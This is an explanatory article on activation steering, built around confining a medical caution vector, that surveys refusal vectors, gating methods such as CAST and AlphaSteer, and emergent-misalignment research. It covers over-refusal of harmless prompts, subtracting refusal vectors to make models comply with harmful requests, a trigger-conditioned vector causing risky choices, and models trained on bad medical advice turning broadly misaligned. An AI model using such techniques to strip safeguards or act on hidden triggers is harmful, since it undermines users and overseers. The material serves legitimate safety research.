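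Gradient descent is a good way to train the vector when a company can write the reply it wants, such as a safe completion followed by a referral. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues that gradient-trained vectors steer better than differences in means and preserve more of the text's quality. However, gradient descent may find a vector that raises the probability of the training replies for reasons unrelated to caution.

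### Clamping a sparse-autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder offers ready-made directions. For each feature j, it computes an activity fⱼ(h) from the activation h, and it stores a direction dⱼ that says what the feature contributes to the activation. Clamping sets the activity to a chosen value c:

h′ = h + (c − fⱼ(h)) dⱼ

If a caution feature has an activity of 1.5 on the warfarin question and the developer clamps it to 4, the intervention adds 2.5 times the feature's direction. If the activity is already 4, it adds nothing. Ordinary steering adds the same amount in both cases, so it can overshoot on prompts the model was already treating carefully. Clamping still raises the feature to 4 on the algebra prompt, where its activity would normally be zero.

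The developer also has to find a suitable feature. Joad and colleagues found a group of features tied to legal disclaimers, which is encouraging, but steering with one might add standard wording without the bleeding warning.

### How training data changes the usable strengths

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) used the same formula, difference in means, to build refusal vectors from seven safety datasets, with 128 refused and 128 answered requests from each. They scaled every vector to length 1 and applied it at layer 16 of two models, Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They subtracted the vector on harmful requests to make the models comply, and added it on harmless ones to make them refuse.

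A prompt "flips" if some steering strength produces the opposite behaviour in an intact reply. It is "lost" if the reply degenerates, usually into repetition, before it flips. The table also includes a random direction and a vector built from activations at the answer letter in Panickssery and colleagues' two-option questions. Each cell gives the result for Tülu and then for Llama.

| Source of the vector | Prompts lost, both directions | Harmless prompts flipped to refusal |
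|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 1.0%, 2.8% | 99.0%, 98.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 1.8%, 4.2% | 100%, 97.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 5.3%, 15.0% | 100%, 96.3% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 21.6%, 18.1% | 100%, 81.7% |
| Two-option questions, answer letter | 54.3%, 47.3% | 32.1%, 4.4% |
| Random direction | 14.8%, 11.6% | 24.7%, 5.7% |

The answer-letter vector did badly on both measures, which fits the weak effect of such a vector on Llama 2's free text. The random direction lost fewer prompts than the answer-letter vector, but mainly because it had little effect at most strengths.

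Good data widens the range of usable strengths by letting the vector change the model's behaviour well before the text breaks down. When the researchers subtracted the WildGuardMix vector on Tülu, the model complied with 39% of the requests in one harmful benchmark at strength 4 and with 80% at strength 6, where only 1% of replies degenerated. At strength 8, 18% degenerated, and at strength 10, 78% did. The Do-Not-Answer vector broke the model at about the same point, with 73% of replies degenerating at strength 10, but it had brought compliance to only 30% at strength 6 and often failed to change the behaviour before the text broke down.

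Those figures come from steering towards less refusal. The company wants to steer towards more, and in that direction most datasets could make the model refuse nearly every harmless prompt at some strength. The choice of data therefore mattered less on Tülu, though it still mattered on Llama. But these vectors produce refusals, and the study did not test whether good data would widen the range for a vector that adds warnings.

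Bodin and colleagues named their method after the idea that the best data for steering a model is the data that trained it. Their results support this only weakly. Three of the seven datasets came from Tülu's training mixture and steered better on average than the other four, but they also did better on Llama, which is not known to have trained on any of them. On Tülu, steering with CoCoNot, one of the three, lost 5.9% of prompts when only its refused requests came from the training mixture and 26.7% when its answered requests did too. Whatever the reason, the datasets differed greatly in how well they steered.

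One failed selection resembles the three-number example. The researchers ranked examples by how likely they were to have been in a model's training data, then built vectors from the top 128 refused and top 128 answered examples. With one ranking method on Llama, 40.9% of prompts were lost, compared with an average of 3.9% for random selections. The refused and answered examples came from different mixes of datasets. WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the refused examples and 74 of the answered ones, while CoCoNot supplied 41 refused and 5 answered. The subtraction therefore captured differences between the datasets as well as the difference between refusing and answering.

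### Choosing the layer and strength

With a vector for every layer, the developer can try each one at several strengths. Hundia and colleagues tested 22 layers at five strengths, which takes 110 runs for each behaviour. They then asked whether the training activations alone could identify a good layer. Their measure, the discriminability index d′, comes from earlier work by Joschka Braun and others. It places each training activation a on the line between the two averages:

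κ(a) = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

Here μ is the midpoint between the averages and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The average cautious text sits at κ = 1 and the average plain one at κ = −1. The index is the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread around them:

d′ = |mean κ⁺ − mean κ⁻| / √(½ (var κ⁺ + var κ⁻))

If the spread on each side is 0.65, d′ is 2 / 0.65, or about 3.1. A larger d′ means less overlap between the two sets.

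The team tested this on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and five behaviours, including flattery and hallucination but not medical caution. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement from the full search. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97% and took 15 runs instead of 110.

In free text, the result depended on where the researchers recorded the activations. When they averaged over all the reply's tokens, the top-ranked layer gave 89% of the best improvement and the top three gave 100%. Recording at the last prompt token, with the instruction still in place, gave 80% and 99%. Recording at the last token of the reply gave only 33% and 90%, and also produced the weakest steering. These are medians, and some cases were much worse. For Llama's tendency to express a survival instinct, the top three layers reached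 a score of 0.50 with averaged activations, while the best layer reached 0.76.

A set of pairs can have a high d′ without isolating caution. In the three-number example, suppose that activations in each set have a spread of 1 in every direction. The comparison between medical-cautious and general-plain texts then has a d′ of 3.6, while the clean comparison has a d′ of 2. The first is higher because topic also helps to separate the two sets. A developer can use d′ to compare layers for one set of pairs, but should not use it to decide which set of pairs is better.

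Strength still has to be tested on held-out questions. Hundia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the behaviour and fluency of each reply, and they rejected any combination of layer and strength that made more than about an eighth of the replies not fluent. Without this filter, a judge model might count nonsense as success, for example by scoring it as hallucination. AutoLexSteer instead looks for the setting with the best steering score and the smallest rise in perplexity. For the medical assistant, the score should reward the bleeding warning itself. General ability must be tested separately, because fluent text can still contain worse reasoning.

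Before scaling, vectors from the same study can differ in length by a factor of two. Those that Bodin and colleagues built for Tülu ranged from about 2.8 to 5.9. Xenos and colleagues scale each vector to length 1 and make the steering strength proportional to the size of each token's activation.

### Variation between prompts

A steering strength that works on average can still fail on a particular question. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat. They found that its effects varied across inputs and that steering backfired on a sizeable share of them. A bias towards certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", explained part of this variation. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests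 that the difficulty depends more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

The vectors also transferred best to new prompts when the model already tended to show the behaviour without steering. The company's assistant is not careful enough by default, so a caution vector may transfer less well to new prompts.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis posted as a preprint in February 2026, looked for causes in the training activations. He used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes, with Llama 2 7B Chat. For each test question x, he measured

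Δm(x) = [logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)] with steering − [logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)] without steering

A logit is a token's score before softmax, y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ is the other answer. If Δm is negative, steering has backfired on that question. An average over many questions can hide these cases, so Braun also reported how often they occurred.

Greater separation (d′) and greater agreement between pairs in the training data both predicted more reliable steering. Braun calculated agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Agreement would be low if half of a company's pairs contrasted a bleeding warning with no warning and the other half contrasted a flat refusal with an answer. If those two differences were perpendicular and equally long, their average would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A developer can check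 separation and agreement before generating any steered replies.

These checks apply to a whole dataset and cannot be used to predict which patient will get a worse answer. Hundia and colleagues tested whether an output's position on the line between the two averages showed if steering had worked on that prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the position was an almost perfect indicator for three behaviours but close to useless for the other two, survival instinct and flattery. In free text, the results were inconsistent across models and behaviours. A company would therefore have to read or score the replies.

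Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven wordings of the training prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. He concluded that adding one fixed vector is often too simple to match how the model represents a behaviour.

### One vector, four tasks

In a November 2026 note, Hewitt challenges the stronger claim that a direction in activation space is a concept. He tests two ideas that are often part of this claim: that a larger multiple of a direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

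To test the idea about size, Hewitt trained one vector v together with four strengths. Adding α₁v steered the model towards one task, α₂v towards another, and so on. Each strength affected only its own task. One task was writing with negative sentiment. In another experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered well for their own task, but whose sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task.

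Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, using objectives designed to produce this behaviour. The experiments prove that such vectors exist in common language models, but they don't show how often a difference in means behaves this way. A sceptic could object that the vectors are unnatural and that averages of real activations are safer. Hewitt replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural". He accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts.

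Other evidence counts against treating a steering vector as a concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should decompose it into features for that concept. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. The autoencoder might be partly at fault, since its features are themselves imperfect labels. Even so, the steering methods and the autoencoder clearly do not identify the same thing.

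A vector can be useful even if it is not a concept, but a developer can claim only that adding it made replies more careful at a given layer and strength, on prompts like the tested ones. This limit matters for methods that vary the strength during use, such as ALTSTEER and the method of Ji and colleagues. If a medical assistant gives good warnings at strengths 4 and 8, Hewitt's experiment means the developer still has to test it at 6.

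## Can one vector act only on medical questions?

The simplest form of steering adds the same vector, αv, to the model's activations on every prompt. One way to confine the effect to medicine is to add a gate that applies the vector only to medical prompts. Without a gate, any difference in the steering's effect between medical and other prompts has to arise in the layers after the steering point.

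### The argument from linearity

Suppose those later layers were linear. They would turn the activation h into next-token scores by multiplying it by a fixed matrix W and adding a constant b. Steering would then change the scores by

[W(h + αv) + b] − [Wh + b] = αWv

The activation cancels, so the shift is the same on every prompt. If the vector raised the score of "Check" by 2 on the warfarin question, it would also raise it by 2 on the algebra problem. Shifting scores on medical prompts alone therefore requires later layers that respond non-linearly to the vector.

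Equal shifts in scores can still look selective, because softmax turns them into unequal shifts in probability. Suppose "Check" has a 30% chance of opening the reply to the warfarin question and a 0.01% chance of opening the reply to the algebra problem. Raising its score by 2 lifts the first probability to 76% but the second only to 0.07%, so the algebra reply hardly changes. At high strengths, the algebra reply changes too. A vector five times as strong raises the score by 10, and the algebra reply then opens with "Check" 69% of the time.

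The argument is nearly exact when the vector is added after the last layer, because only the final normalisation, which divides the activation by its size, makes the shift in scores depend on the prompt. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a last-layer vector that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance in mathematics. They added it at every token, but it mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the reply. They attribute this dependence on context to softmax.

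At earlier layers, the argument holds only approximately. Adding the vector v at a small strength α changes the scores by roughly αJ(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The change in the scores is proportional to α, but J(x) depends on the prompt x, so the same vector can affect some prompts more than others.

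In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) measured how much a single layer's Jacobian varies between prompts. They sampled 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and scored the similarity of their dominant directions from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where even prompts about the same concept scored only around 0.5. Steering tends to work best in the middle layers, so the equal-shift argument is weakest where developers usually add the vector.

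Sinii's team tracked how the shift caused by steering changes through the later layers. In a linear model, the shift would point the same way for every token. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine similarity between each token's shift and the average shift was at least 0.8 one layer later. It then fell, though never below 0.3, and rose again towards the end. The tokens therefore share a common shift, which the context partly redirects.

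### How a constant vector can act conditionally

The three-number example from the previous section can show how a non-linear layer produces selectivity. A plain medical text sits at (3, 0, 0), the algebra problem at (0, 0, 0), and the caution vector is (0, 2, 0). Suppose one unit in a later feed-forward step computes

max(0, topic + caution − 3)

Without steering, the unit outputs 0 on both prompts. With the vector added, it outputs 2 on the medical text and still 0 on the algebra problem. The unit works as an implicit "if medical" test, although the vector contains no information about topic. At twice the strength, the unit outputs 4 on the medical text and 1 on the algebra problem, so the vector now affects both.

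Selectivity also depends on steering strength in experiments that steer towards caution. Joad and colleagues found that the gap between refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the strength increased further. This is partly unavoidable, since neither rate can exceed 100%.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used a constant vector to produce conditional behaviour in Gemma 3 12B. They trained the vector to make the model choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise, and they added it at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present. Accuracy on new examples of the same kind was close to 100%.

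The researchers tentatively explain this through attention. Each token forms a query that determines which earlier tokens it draws information from. The vector may change the last token's query so that it draws information from the trigger when one is present. When the researchers restored the original queries at every layer, the trigger stopped working. The experiment shows that a constant vector can have a conditional effect, though a medical subject is harder to detect than a fixed phrase.

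### Training a vector on bad medical advice

The closest test of a vector confined to medicine comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one subject starts to behave badly on unrelated ones. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to give bad medical advice without behaving badly on other subjects, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Their vectors made advice worse, which is the opposite of what the company wants.

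GPT-4o generated the data, which covered 12 medical topics with 10 subtopics each. Every question had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Training used 6,000 harmful answers from 10 of the topics, and testing used new questions from all 12. A judge model also rated replies to open-ended questions unrelated to medicine. The steering experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 48 layers.

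The researchers trained three kinds of add-on at layer 24: a single steering vector, found by gradient descent, and two low-rank adapters, of rank 1 and rank 32. The adapters are small trainable matrices added to the model's frozen weights. An adapter's output depends on its input, so an adapter could itself detect whether a question is medical. The steering vector is the same on every prompt, so it is the relevant case here.

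A model trained only on the harmful medical answers also made harmful suggestions on other subjects. The team first tried to prevent this by mixing in good advice from other domains. The misalignment still spread when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. With one part bad advice to twelve parts good, it no longer spread, but the model also barely learned to give bad medical advice.

The team then penalised changes in behaviour outside medicine. The training loss became

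loss = cross-entropy on bad medical answers + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the target answer. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty. For two probability distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Suppose that on a question about savings, the original model gives good advice with probability 0.9 and bad advice with probability 0.1. If the vector changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is

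0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If it changes them only to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is about 0.01, and with no change it is zero. In training, the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary instead of two outcomes.

For the penalty, GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a structurally similar one in another domain, such as finance. The researchers computed the divergence on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers to the rewritten questions. The penalty produced narrow versions of all three add-ons, including the steering vector. The table gives the team's approximate results, showing the best case for the penalty.

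| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned replies to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 60% | 40% |
| One part bad medical advice, twelve parts good advice elsewhere | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

The narrow steering vector shows that one constant vector can change medical answers while leaving answers to general questions largely alone. The linearity argument implies that the later layers must produce this difference. However, the 0% result comes from a small set of open-ended questions, so other replies may have changed, and these questions do not test algebra.

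A weak penalty can also hide the problem. With smaller values of λ, some models gave no misaligned replies at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained add-on. The general direction was still there but too weak to affect the replies. At higher values of λ, scaling up did not have this effect. A company that trains a narrow caution vector at one strength should therefore test it at higher strengths too.

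### Other ways to limit the spread

Mixing in other data can work better than it did for Soligo's team. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a different set of bad medical advice. Without a defence, 19.8% of its replies to general questions were misaligned. Mixing in 5% randomly chosen benign examples lowered this to 4.4%. Leaving out refusals and choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did lowered it to 1.5%. The rate of bad medical advice stayed at about 52% in each case. These are single runs, and the added data were general instructions rather than advice from other domains.

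The same study shows why the penalty should apply only outside medicine. When Kaczér's team applied a KL penalty to the bad medical advice itself, misaligned replies to general questions fell to 1.6%, but bad medical advice also fell, from 51.7% to 35.8%. The penalty pulled the model back towards its original answers on the subject it was supposed to learn.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that training a model on a mix of harmful and benign data can leave it behaving well in ordinary tests but misbehaving when a prompt contains cues from the harmful data. If the same happened with a medical vector, a test on general questions could miss a change that appears in a story set in a hospital.

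### Why training favours the general vector

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general versions of each add-on to find out why training favours broad misalignment. They measured efficiency by rescaling each add-on and recording its loss on the bad medical answers at each size. The narrow versions typically needed to be larger, and even at their best size they had a higher loss than the general ones.

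To measure stability, they mixed noise into each trained add-on x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here y is a random direction perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. The loss rose faster for the narrow versions at every noise level. When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow vector and adapters became general.

The general versions also moved the model's predictions about twice as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, on both medical and general questions. The penalty covered only non-medical subjects, so the difference on medical questions suggests that the general direction has unusually large effects on later layers. Soligo and colleagues conclude that training favours general misalignment because it is the more efficient and stable solution. They acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and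 that they have not tested whether the measures predict how other models will generalise.

A participant in the forum discussion of the work objected that the difference in loss is unsurprising. The narrow versions had to satisfy an additional penalty, so one would expect them to fit the medical answers less well. The return to the general solution is stronger evidence, because both versions then had the same objective.

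Another explanation from the discussion is that the narrow solution pays heavily whenever its implicit "if medical" test misfires. Suppose a general vector gives each target token a probability of 0.80. Its loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22. A narrow vector might give 0.90 on the 95% of questions that it treats as medical and 0.01 on the other 5%. Its average probability is higher, at 0.86, but its loss is

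0.95 × (−ln 0.90) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.33

Most of that loss comes from the few misfires. A sceptic in the discussion replied that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Proponents of the account answered that the test can reduce confidence without failing outright. For example, a model that is only 95% sure a question about jaw pain is medical rather than dental must be less confident in the bad answer. With a general vector, the model doesn't have to judge whether a question is medical. If this account is right, bad advice should become less confident as questions look less medical, but its proponents had not tested this. The account also doesn't explain why models represent bad medical advice and other bad behaviour with a shared direction.

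### From worse advice to more careful advice

The result would apply to caution only if caution also has a direction that later layers can combine with the medical subject of a prompt. Soligo's team showed this only for harmful advice. The developer would also need to train the vector by gradient descent on careful answers, because a difference in means includes no penalty for changing answers to non-medical questions.

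Good behaviour can also spread between subjects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to show traits such as honesty and admitting uncertainty. Training these traits only in health conversations also improved results on deception and other tests outside health. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to refuse toxic requests can also make it refuse harmless prompts that it represents similarly to toxic ones. Both studies changed the model's weights rather than adding a vector, but they suggest that a caution vector trained without a penalty would also act outside medicine.

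Caution may spread most to prompts that resemble the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice and other harmful data, then tested them on 822 chat prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model's activations, the more harmful the reply tended to be after training. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. If caution spreads in the same way, steering could change the answer to a pension question more than the answer to an algebra problem, because the pension question also asks for advice.

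Li's team also disputes that there is one general misalignment direction. Soligo's team had found cosine similarities above 0.8 between directions from models trained on different harmful data. In Li's experiments with an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. A developer therefore cannot assume that a penalty on one kind of text will also protect very different kinds.

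As with contrast pairs, the penalty data should match the medical data in length and format. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but that differences in response length explained much of this apparent recovery.

The data would also have to include medical text that needs no extra caution, such as the pharmacology exam question and the hospital story. Soligo's penalty protected advice in other domains, which is not enough to protect these. The company could add such prompts and penalise any departure from the original model's answers. The vector would then need a finer distinction than "if medical", because it would have to change the answer for someone asking whether to take ibuprofen but not for a student asking which enzyme metabolises warfarin. If the forum explanation is right, the vector would work least well on questions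 that either person could ask, such as "Does ibuprofen interact with warfarin?"

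## Gates that switch steering on only for the domain

A company with an ordinary caution vector, rather than one trained to stay narrow, can use a gate to restrict it to medical prompts. The gate tests each prompt, or each token, and adds one factor to the steering formula:

h′ = h + g(h) αv

Here g(h) is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. While the gate is closed, the model runs exactly as it would without steering, so its answer to the algebra problem cannot change. Steering can cause damage outside medicine only on prompts where the gate opens by mistake. The same kind of gate can switch on a trained adapter instead of a vector.

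### Conditional activation steering

Research on gates usually builds on conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024. CAST uses a behaviour vector v, which is the steering vector (in their case, for refusal), and a condition vector c, which represents a class of prompts, such as requests for health advice.

To build c, the team collects prompts inside and outside the class, averages the activations over all tokens of each prompt, and takes the first principal component of these averages. The two sets of prompts should therefore differ mainly in subject.

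The gate then measures how much of a new prompt's activation lies along c:

proj(h) = ((c · h) / (c · c)) c

g(h) = 1 if cos(h, proj(h)) > θ, and 0 otherwise

The projection is the part of h that points along c, and the cosine similarity is the length of that part divided by the length of h. Suppose c is (1, 0, 0) and the warfarin question has the activation (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. The projection is (3, 0, 0), so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. A prompt at (1, 0, 7) would score only 0.14, so a threshold θ of 0.3 would separate the two. But a prompt at (−3, 0, 4) would also score 0.6, because the formula ignores whether the projection points the same way as c or the opposite way. In practice, the team also applies tanh to each number in the projection, which limits the largest ones, and says this makes the gate more predictable.

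A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison, since at some layers the prompts in the class have the lower similarity. The search covers the first half of the layers and keeps the combination with the best F1 score on the training prompts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of gate openings that are correct, and recall is the share of prompts in the class that open the gate. The best thresholds varied widely between models. They were between 0 and 0.1 for several conditions on Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmful prompts on Zephyr, another open model.

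For health prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, the gate opens when the cosine similarity at layer 3 exceeds 0.012, and steering then adds the refusal vector at layers 17 to 24. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so this gate relies on very small differences.

The check runs once, while the model processes the prompt. If the gate opens, the model adds the behaviour vector as it generates each token.

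Developers can combine conditions with an OR rule, which opens the gate if any of them holds, for example "if the prompt is about health or law, then refuse". False openings add up under such a rule. If five gates each opened wrongly on 4% of prompts, and their errors were independent, the combined gate would open wrongly on about 18%. Developers can also reverse the comparison, so that the vector acts on exactly the prompts it previously left alone. A developer could use this to build a health assistant that refuses everything except health questions, without listing the other subjects.

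### The test on harmful prompts

Lee and colleagues first tested whether a gate could make models refuse only harmful prompts. They built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and 4,050 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, followed by the rate on harmless ones.

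| Model | No steering | Refusal vector on every prompt | Refusal vector with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3%, 1.0% | 98.0%, 91.8% | 83.3%, 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8%, 0.0% | 100%, 96.4% | 90.7%, 2.2% |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8%, 0.2% | 99.3%, 94.8% | 88.2%, 6.8% |
| Danube 3 Chat 4B | 46.2%, 0.6% | 77.1%, 46.0% | 69.8%, 1.8% |

The gate removed nearly all the needless refusals, but also some wanted ones. On Hermes, the refusal rate for harmful prompts was about 15 points lower with the gate than without it, which suggests that the gate stayed closed on a fair number of harmful prompts.

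The gate was tested on an easy comparison, because Alpaca prompts such as "Name two countries that use the Euro as their currency" have little in common with requests for insults or criminal plans. The scoring also has the same weakness as the phrase search that Son's team used. It counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "harmful", "consequences" and "sorry", so it would also count some useful medical warnings as refusals.

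### Five categories, including health

The second test is closer to the company's problem. GPT-4o rewrote Alpaca instructions so that each had versions about sexual content, legal opinion, hate speech, crime planning and health consultation. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three factors affecting digestive well-being". The rewrites kept the original's first word and approximate length, so the versions differed mainly in subject.

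For each category, Lee's team used 700 prompts as positive examples and 3,500 prompts, drawn from the other categories and the original instructions, as negative examples. They repeated the positive examples five times to balance the two sets, and kept 500 prompts per category for testing. They could add refusal to a chosen category while the model still answered the others. They chart the refusal rates but give no error rate for the health gate in the text.

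They also reversed the comparison so that the model would answer one category and refuse the rest. This also worked on four categories not used to build the vectors, including financial advice and gambling. It worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. Across categories, the gate was more effective when the target prompts were further in meaning from the others, measured by the average cosine distance between sentence embeddings. A medical gate should therefore be worse at separating medical questions from nutrition, fitness or veterinary questions than from algebra.

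Nothing in the health prompt "Create a suggestion for treating common cold symptoms effectively" indicates that a patient is about to act on the answer. A condition vector built from such prompts would probably detect health as a topic, and so open the gate for the pharmacology exam question too.

Neither the main text nor the appendices report results on MMLU, GSM8K or any other test of general ability. The gated models seldom refused harmless prompts, but this does not show whether their answers were correct.

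### A gate that opened on mathematics

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with CAST, which was set to steer only on harmful prompts. With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B all scored 0% on 100-problem samples from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. Without steering, they scored between 79% and 96% on GSM8K.

The researchers traced the failure on Llama to the gate, which opened when a prompt's similarity to the condition vector fell below a threshold. Most mathematics problems fell below that threshold too. A gate that opens on low similarity can open on any unrelated prompt, including kinds that were missing from the training data. Lee and colleagues set their health gates to open on high similarity, which makes this failure less likely. But a grid search selects whichever direction fits the training prompts better, so a developer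 has to check how the gate behaves on unrelated prompts.

Lee's team published no settings for harmful prompts on these three models, so Sheng's group had to find their own. Better settings may exist, so this result does not prove that CAST always damages mathematics. But it shows that a gate can pass a test on harmless instructions and still switch steering on for an entire subject.

### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

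AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no test with a matrix that computes a different steering vector for each prompt:

h′ = h + λΔh, where Δ = MP

Here λ is the steering strength and M and P are matrices. P should turn every benign activation into zero, and M should turn what remains of a harmful activation into the refusal vector r. In the company's case, non-medical prompts would replace the benign prompts, and medical questions would replace the harmful ones.

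To find P, the developer writes the benign activations as the columns of a matrix H and looks for unit vectors u with HHᵀu = 0. For any such u,

‖Hᵀu‖² = uᵀHHᵀu = 0

so Hᵀu = 0, which means that u is perpendicular to every benign activation. These vectors span the null space of H. If U is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space, then P = UUᵀ. For a benign activation h, Uᵀh = 0, and therefore

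Ph = U(Uᵀh) = 0

h′ = h + λMPh = h

The benign activation stays the same whatever λ and M are. The developer can then fit M to the harmful prompts alone, using least squares with a penalty on large values, so that MPh is close to r.

Suppose the benign activations are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The direction perpendicular to both is (0, 0, 1), so P keeps only the third number. P turns a harmful prompt's activation of (1, 1, 2) into (0, 0, 2), which M can map to r. Because the operation is linear, a prompt whose third number is 1 receives half of r, so AlphaSteer works like a gate that can be partly open.

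With real data the guarantee is only approximate, because about 14,000 benign prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions leave hardly any direction completely unused. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues of HHᵀ as unused. On Llama, the other 40% held between 96% and 99% of the squared length of new benign activations. P removes the component in those directions, and the steering acts on the small remainder.

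The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The jailbreak prompts are harmful questions disguised using seven methods to get past a model's safety training. XSTest is the set of safe requests that sound risky.

| Method | Jailbreak prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.6% | 97.2% | 67% | 96% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 71.6% | 2% | 1% |
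| CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 65% | 95% |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the gain in refusals and of the model's mathematical ability. The results on the other two models were similar. GSM8K accuracy rose from 81% to 84% on Llama and stayed at 79% on Gemma. With only 100 problems per test, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The protection depends on how well the benign prompts cover what users will ask. On Llama, cutting them from 14,000 to 3,000 lowered the share of safe XSTest prompts answered from 91.2% to 58%, and GSM8K accuracy from 84% to 78%. But the benign prompts need not include examples of every subject. Removing all the mathematics from the set left GSM8K accuracy at 84% on Llama and lowered it from 95% to 91% on Qwen.

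To keep steering from affecting the pharmacology exam question, the company would have to include exam questions in the benign set. P would then remove the directions found in the activations for exam questions, many of which probably mark a prompt as being about drugs. Steering could act only on whatever else distinguishes a patient's question. If little is left, the vector will be weak on the warfarin question, or M will have to magnify small differences and their noise.

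One of the team's examples is a health question, in which a user asks Gemma for good foods to give a sick girlfriend. The unsteered model and the model with AlphaSteer both offer a list. With CAST, the reply begins "I'm sorry, I can give medical advice" and then contradicts itself about whether it can. When a gate turns steering on by mistake, the result can therefore be muddled text as well as a refusal.

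### Closer fits to the training data

CAST summarises a whole class of prompts in one vector. That may suit hate speech better than medicine, where prompts about doses, rashes and pregnancy may have little in common. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead keep every training activation. For a new prompt, they find the most similar stored activations and take a majority vote among their labels.

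They used this vote to choose the sign of the steering strength in a logic task in which a model had to judge whether an argument was valid, regardless of whether its conclusion was believable. On Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 77.8% without steering, 81.0% with an adapted version of CAST and 92.6% with the vote. On Qwen 2.5 3B, neither method changed accuracy by more than one percentage point. Keeping individual examples can therefore improve accuracy a lot, but only on some models.

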